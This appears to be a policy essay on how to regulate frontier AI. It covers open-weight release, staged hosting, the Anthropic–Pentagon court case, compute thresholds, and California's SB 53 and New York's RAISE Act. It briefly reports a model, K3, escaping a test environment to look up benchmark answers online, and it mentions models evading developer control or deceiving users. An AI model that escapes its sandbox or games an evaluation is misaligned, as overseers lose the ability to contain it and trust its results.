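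Open weights also protect users from losing access. A hospital that had built its software on Claude Fable 5 lost the model overnight in June 2026. If it had run an open-weight Moonshot model on its own machines, neither Moonshot nor a government could have switched off that copy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge against such a loss, but warn that they are more politically exposed than people assume.

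Defenders have another reason to want open weights. A small firm that does not qualify for verified access to a hosted model could search its own code with K3.1 Pro without sending anyone a list of unrepaired flaws. Moonshot's cuts also affect that firm, because defenders often need to show that a flaw is exploitable before deciding what to repair first.

### What a duty on the provider can achieve

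A duty to test a model before publishing its weights suits this case well, because the provider needs only the model and a laboratory to meet it. K3 was available on Moonshot's servers for up to 11 days before the weights were due, and the two governments published their results within a week of its launch. K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November, 12 days after its launch, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

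A law could require providers to offer a model only as a hosted service for a set period before releasing its weights, with a longer period for models with more dangerous skills. Defenders could use the hosted version to find and repair flaws while the provider could still suspend attackers. Henderson and Lemley mention that a US government agency considered this kind of staged release in 2024. A three-month delay would be useful if the model were ahead of every open rival, but almost pointless if an equally capable open model were already available.

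The tests for a downloadable model should be stricter than those for a hosted one, because the provider cannot correct mistakes after release. Constantin reports that in August K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The weights were already public by then, so Moonshot could try to prevent such behaviour in the next version but could not repair the copies people already had.

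After release, any remaining checks fall to the companies that rent out chips. Storing K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at four bits each takes 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 H100s. Few people own that much hardware, so many users will need a host, and the host can check who they are. But the November export rule doesn't apply below 759 chips, and a criminal could choose a smaller model that fits on a single machine.

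A duty based on a model's capabilities will do the most good when it covers an ability that no open model has yet and that would be very dangerous if misused. When several open models already have an ability, repairing vulnerable software is likely to help more than weakening the next model.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A provider can also be unable to see how its model is used when it has only one customer. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to respect its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

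The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court's decision still stood in mid-November.

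Anthropic told the appeals court that it could not see how the military used Claude on classified networks. If that is true, the company would have had to rely on officials or news reports to learn whether the military was keeping to the limits Anthropic wanted.

That account may be compatible with the majority's conclusion. Anthropic trains Claude, shapes which requests it refuses and supplies new versions, so it could influence the model before delivery without being able to observe its use afterwards. A commander might reasonably worry that the model would refuse an order at a critical moment, even if nobody at Anthropic was watching. Similarly, Moonshot could weaken K3.1 Pro but cannot see who is running it.

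Anthropic had one advantage over Meta, since it knew its customer and could negotiate a contract. But a contract cannot impose a limit that the customer refuses, so Anthropic could either insist and risk losing the business or give way.

The ruling may make other providers more reluctant to insist on limits. Monitoring or a remote off switch would help a provider enforce them, but a military customer could see either as a security weakness and may prefer an open-weight model, whose provider cannot monitor its use or shut it off. Congress could instead write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to keep records for inspectors with security clearance, who could examine the classified networks that Anthropic cannot see.

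## Arguments for regulating the model, the use or the company

A law that limited what the Pentagon may do with Claude would regulate a use. Lawmakers could instead regulate the model, for example by requiring tests before release, or the company, by supervising how it trains, secures and runs everything it makes. Most people who favour one approach accept some role for the others, but they disagree about which of the three should determine whether the law applies.

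### Toolmakers and their customers

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, compares the creator of a model to the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor, who cannot guarantee that people won't use the product for harm. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Howard predicts that if the law makes creators liable for such harm, only large companies with strong legal teams will be able to make general-purpose tools. He would regulate risky applications in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

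a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, makes a similar comparison with hammers. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer, but has no special regime for making hammers. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher and entrepreneur, prefers electric motors, according to Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?*. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so he thinks it makes more sense to regulate those products.

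Wang and colleagues give a more detailed version of the argument. They say that the usual tests of a model, often multiple-choice questions, seldom resemble the work people do with it, and that prompting and fine-tuning can change the results. Even a very good test of the model alone would miss how users and organisations behave. For example, a model that summarises patients' notes may be safe in a clinic where a doctor checks every summary and dangerous in one where nobody does. They therefore criticise SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that would have made developers assess a model's potential for "critical harm" before release.

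Howard's argument is decisive against requiring providers to guarantee that a model never causes harm, since no provider could do that, but it is much weaker against requiring them to take reasonable precautions. A provider that hosts its own model can make it refuse requests and can close a user's account, whereas the maker of a hammer can neither block a particular use nor take the hammer back. The comparison with a hammer fits a downloaded model better. Wang and colleagues also think providers should bear some responsibility, because a few of them control the systems that everyone else builds on.

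Use-based rules are not always lighter. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses HB 1709, a bill that Texas lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and all business users except small ones to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill also covered AI used in minor steps towards decisions about that access, so an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

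Better drafting could exempt the job advertisement. But lawmakers writing a use-based law still have to specify in advance which uses matter, which may be difficult because people keep finding new uses for the technology.

### Harm that is too severe to punish afterwards

In 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an influential case for regulating the most advanced models. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers find it hard to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that abilities spread when others copy, steal or download models. They proposed safety standards, registration and a way to enforce compliance before release.

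The case for regulating the model is strongest for severe harm. If someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, prosecution will not help the people who have died, and the attacker may be abroad or dead. No company can pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Testing a model before release does not require knowing who the attacker will be.

The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* proposes tiered duties that become stricter as a model becomes more capable. It argues that rules for individual uses will miss sudden progress, systems that escape control and misuse that spans many fields. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want to regulate by model, but they agree that use-based rules are badly suited to some of these risks. If training has made a model deceptive, its users may be the people it deceives, and they will usually be unable to detect or correct the problem.

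Wang and colleagues accept rules on the technology as a last resort, when regulating its uses is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule would do more good than harm. They suggest that filters against fake intimate images might meet these conditions, because an image generator does the damage at once, cheaply and on a large scale. The two camps are therefore closer than the comparison with hammers makes them seem, and differ mainly over how many risks meet the conditions.

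Whether to regulate the model, the use or the company partly depends on what an attacker needs besides the model. Wang and colleagues describe the steps from an intention to a biological attack, which include getting materials, equipment and laboratory skill. A government can screen orders for dangerous materials and license laboratories even if it never sees the attacker's chat with a model. However, AI might help the attacker find ingredients that nobody controls. A hacker needs little more than a computer and a target, so intervening at the model matters more for preventing hacking, but hacking ability is also especially hard to remove from a model without hurting defenders.

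Tests before release also cannot cover everything. A commentary in Fortune (2026) questions whether anyone could predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when a regulator certified the system. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead. That approach would suit a hosted model much better than one on a disconnected network.

### What a compute threshold measures

A model-based law has to define which models it covers, and many bills do this with a compute threshold. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and lawmakers later added a minimum training cost of $100 million so that the bill would not cover cheaper and cheaper models over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research had found models above 10^26 to be especially dangerous. Supporters meant the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

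OpenAI's next leading model, o1, released shortly before the governor's veto, showed that a threshold based on training is a rough measure of a model's ability. o1 works through a problem before answering, and it generally does better with more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming but was almost certainly below the threshold. Developers finish most of a model's training before they release it, but anyone who runs the model can keep giving it more time to work on a problem, and the threshold misses the ability this adds. It would also miss a system in which a hundred small models divide up a task.

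Developers also have to know which computation to count. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, and 1 × 10^25 to have an older model write practice material. The total is 9.5 × 10^25 without the practice material, just below the threshold, and 1.05 × 10^26 with it, just above. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same question about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that keep learning after release. If two states answer differently, a model could be covered in one and exempt in the other, and a company near the threshold has a reason to prefer the lower count.

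Wang and colleagues add that a threshold can cover a harmless climate model and leave out a cheap bot that spreads misinformation. They also warn that companies may change their methods to avoid a technical definition. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which alter genes at random and may be just as risky.

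A law could refer directly to a dangerous ability, such as writing working exploits. But if the duty applies only once a developer discovers the ability, developers have a reason not to look for it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security forbids exporters from deliberately avoiding relevant information for a similar reason. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by requiring every developer above a compute threshold to run certain tests, and basing stricter duties on the results. Compute is a rough proxy for ability, but that is more acceptable when it only decides who must test. A small, capable model such as o1-mini would still go untested.

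### Supervising the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their illustrative law covers any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on advanced AI research and development. The law would apply to a covered company's small models as well as its large ones.

Some proponents of regulating the company compare AI companies to banks. Regulators supervise a bank as well as its products because a failure in the bank's own procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They can approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

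Some dangers do not belong to any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's security systems. Models can also be dangerous in combination. A company might have a highly capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and together they could do what neither could alone. Testing each model separately might not reveal this.

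Regulating the company also reduces arguments about what counts as a new model. Providers constantly adjust their models, and a full safety report for every small change would be excessive. A company-based law could instead require each company to report regularly on dangerous abilities found in anything it trains, stores or runs, and to file an extra report when it makes a decision likely to increase the risk substantially.

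A company might try to stay under the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators would notice, because so few companies are at the frontier, and banking law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one. They are more worried that dangerous abilities will spread to developers too small to be covered. They admit they have no very good answer to that, beyond investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

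In hacking, this has already started to happen with open-weight models such as Kimi K3. An American law could do little about the downloaded copies, however much Moonshot spends. Regulating companies therefore seems better suited to dangers inside the largest laboratories than to misuse by strangers. It also settles only who has duties, so lawmakers would still have to decide how much testing, monitoring or outside inspection to require.

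### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes most of its duties only on developers that meet thresholds for both the model and the company. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a developer of such a model that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about their models, according to Lawfare.

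A start-up that spends $2 billion on training before it sells anything would come under Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test but would avoid most of SB 53, which uses a revenue test. Brookings also reports a worry that the law's thresholds create a regulatory cliff. A company with $490 million in revenue would have much lighter duties than one with $510 million, even if their models were identical.

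California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcome, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and by cause, which can be a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without enough human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of people would not qualify. The state regulates some workplace uses separately through SB 947, signed in September 2026, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

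Lawmakers weakened SB 53 to satisfy opponents, according to a California Assembly analysis. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust a key definition. The last change matters because a fixed compute threshold is likely to become outdated. California has since moved back towards outside checks with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI.

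*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving the government ways to check their claims. Two contributors have since joined companies with an interest in such laws, Ball at OpenAI and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic. The report nevertheless recommends stronger outside evaluation and fuller incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The weakness of this approach is that a company largely writes the standard it must meet, and a vague framework will be easier to follow than a demanding one.

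New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. Unlike California, New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services to run the system and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

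New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by the day the law takes effect. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company that meets the revenue test, $3 million is at most 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. Publicity and the threat of stricter laws may influence these companies more than the fines do. Illinois has passed a comparable law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

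On 29 September 2026, California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in an investigation that includes an incident involving Hugging Face, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The investigation may not be a test of SB 53, because the attorney general can also investigate under other laws.

Congress could still override the states. In June 2026, House members of both parties proposed a federal framework that would displace state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In late September, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed self-regulation. Congress had passed no comprehensive law as of September. The three states have prepared for such a law by letting developers meet some state duties through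 equivalent federal standards, according to *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

A provider can fulfil most of its duties under SB 53 and RAISE without seeing how its model is used, since it can write a framework and test the model in-house. Reporting incidents is harder if the model runs elsewhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both laws place duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered companies that supply computing power. A cloud host that can read prompts the developer never sees therefore has no duty under either law to report what it finds, unless it is itself a frontier developer.

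### When a safeguard in the model beats screening

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the choice between a model-based and a user-based measure depends on what the provider can see. Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious and would each cause $1 million of harm, or $100 million in total.

The provider could build a safeguard into the model that stops half of the harm and costs $20 per user. It would prevent $50 million of harm for $20 million, a net gain of $30 million. The provider could instead screen users for signs of misuse, at $5 per user. Screening stops 90 percent of the malicious users the provider can see, but none of those who use the model through channels that keep no logs or on someone else's computers. If the provider can see a share *v* of the malicious users, the net gain from screening is $(90*v* − 5) million. This is larger than the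 safeguard's net gain only if *v* is more than 35/90, or about 39 percent.

The result changes with the severity of the harm:

| Harm per malicious user | Safeguard, net gain | Screening, 20% visible | Screening, 50% visible | Screening, 90% visible | Visibility at which screening does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | −$15 million | −$3.2 million | −$0.5 million | $3.1 million | Any, but it pays for itself only above 56% |
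| $1 million | $30 million | $13 million | $40 million | $76 million | Above 39% |
| $10 million | $480 million | $175 million | $445 million | $805 million | Above 54% |

If half of the malicious users are visible, screening is the better choice when each would cause $1 million of harm, but the safeguard is better when each would cause $10 million. Screening's main advantage is its low price, which matters less as the harm grows. For extremely severe harm, the costs hardly matter, and about 56 percent of malicious users must be visible for screening to stop as many as the safeguard does.

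The value of screening depends on the share of malicious users the provider can see. A provider might see 60 percent of its traffic but only 30 percent of attackers, if they prefer unlogged channels. Screening would then gain $22 million, less than the safeguard would. A provider that publishes its model's weights sees almost no users, so it would lose nearly all of the $5 million it spent on screening. At $1 million of harm per attacker, a $20 million safeguard would still be worthwhile if it stopped at least a fifth of attackers, but people who download the model can often remove the safeguard.

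Whether using both measures is better than using one depends on how many of the same attackers they stop. With 50 percent visibility, screening stops 45 attackers. If the safeguard then stops half of the remaining 55, the two together prevent $72.5 million of harm at a cost of $25 million. The net gain of $47.5 million is larger than for either measure alone. But both measures might stop the same careless attackers and miss the same skilled ones. If the 50 attackers the safeguard can stop include all 45 that screening catches, together they stop only 50, and the net gain falls to $25 million, less than for either measure alone.

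The calculation also omits losses to honest users. If the safeguard refused legitimate work worth an average of $30 per user, its net gain would disappear. If screening at 50 percent visibility wrongly excluded 1 percent of the honest users visible to the provider, at a cost of $2,000 each, the loss would be about $10 million, enough to eliminate screening's lead over the safeguard.

The calculation also leaves out that the provider pays for both measures, while other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose the provider is liable for a fifth of the harm and can see 30 percent of malicious users. The safeguard would cost it $20 million and save it $10 million in damages, so the provider would not install it. Screening would cost $5 million and save $5.4 million in damages, so the provider would screen users, even though the safeguard would be better for society by $8 million. Greater liability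 could correct this, but only up to the amount the provider can pay.

Averages also obscure the risk of catastrophe. If one of the malicious users caused $100 million of harm and the other 99 caused none, the expected gains would be the same, but the safeguard would prevent either all of the harm or none of it. A government might reasonably pay more than the expected gains to avoid the second outcome, especially if the harm is a pandemic.

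Outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures because they do not know how much misuse each provider can see or how often its safeguards fail. A company-based law could require large providers to report both, including the share of their traffic that they do not log or that runs on other companies' machines.
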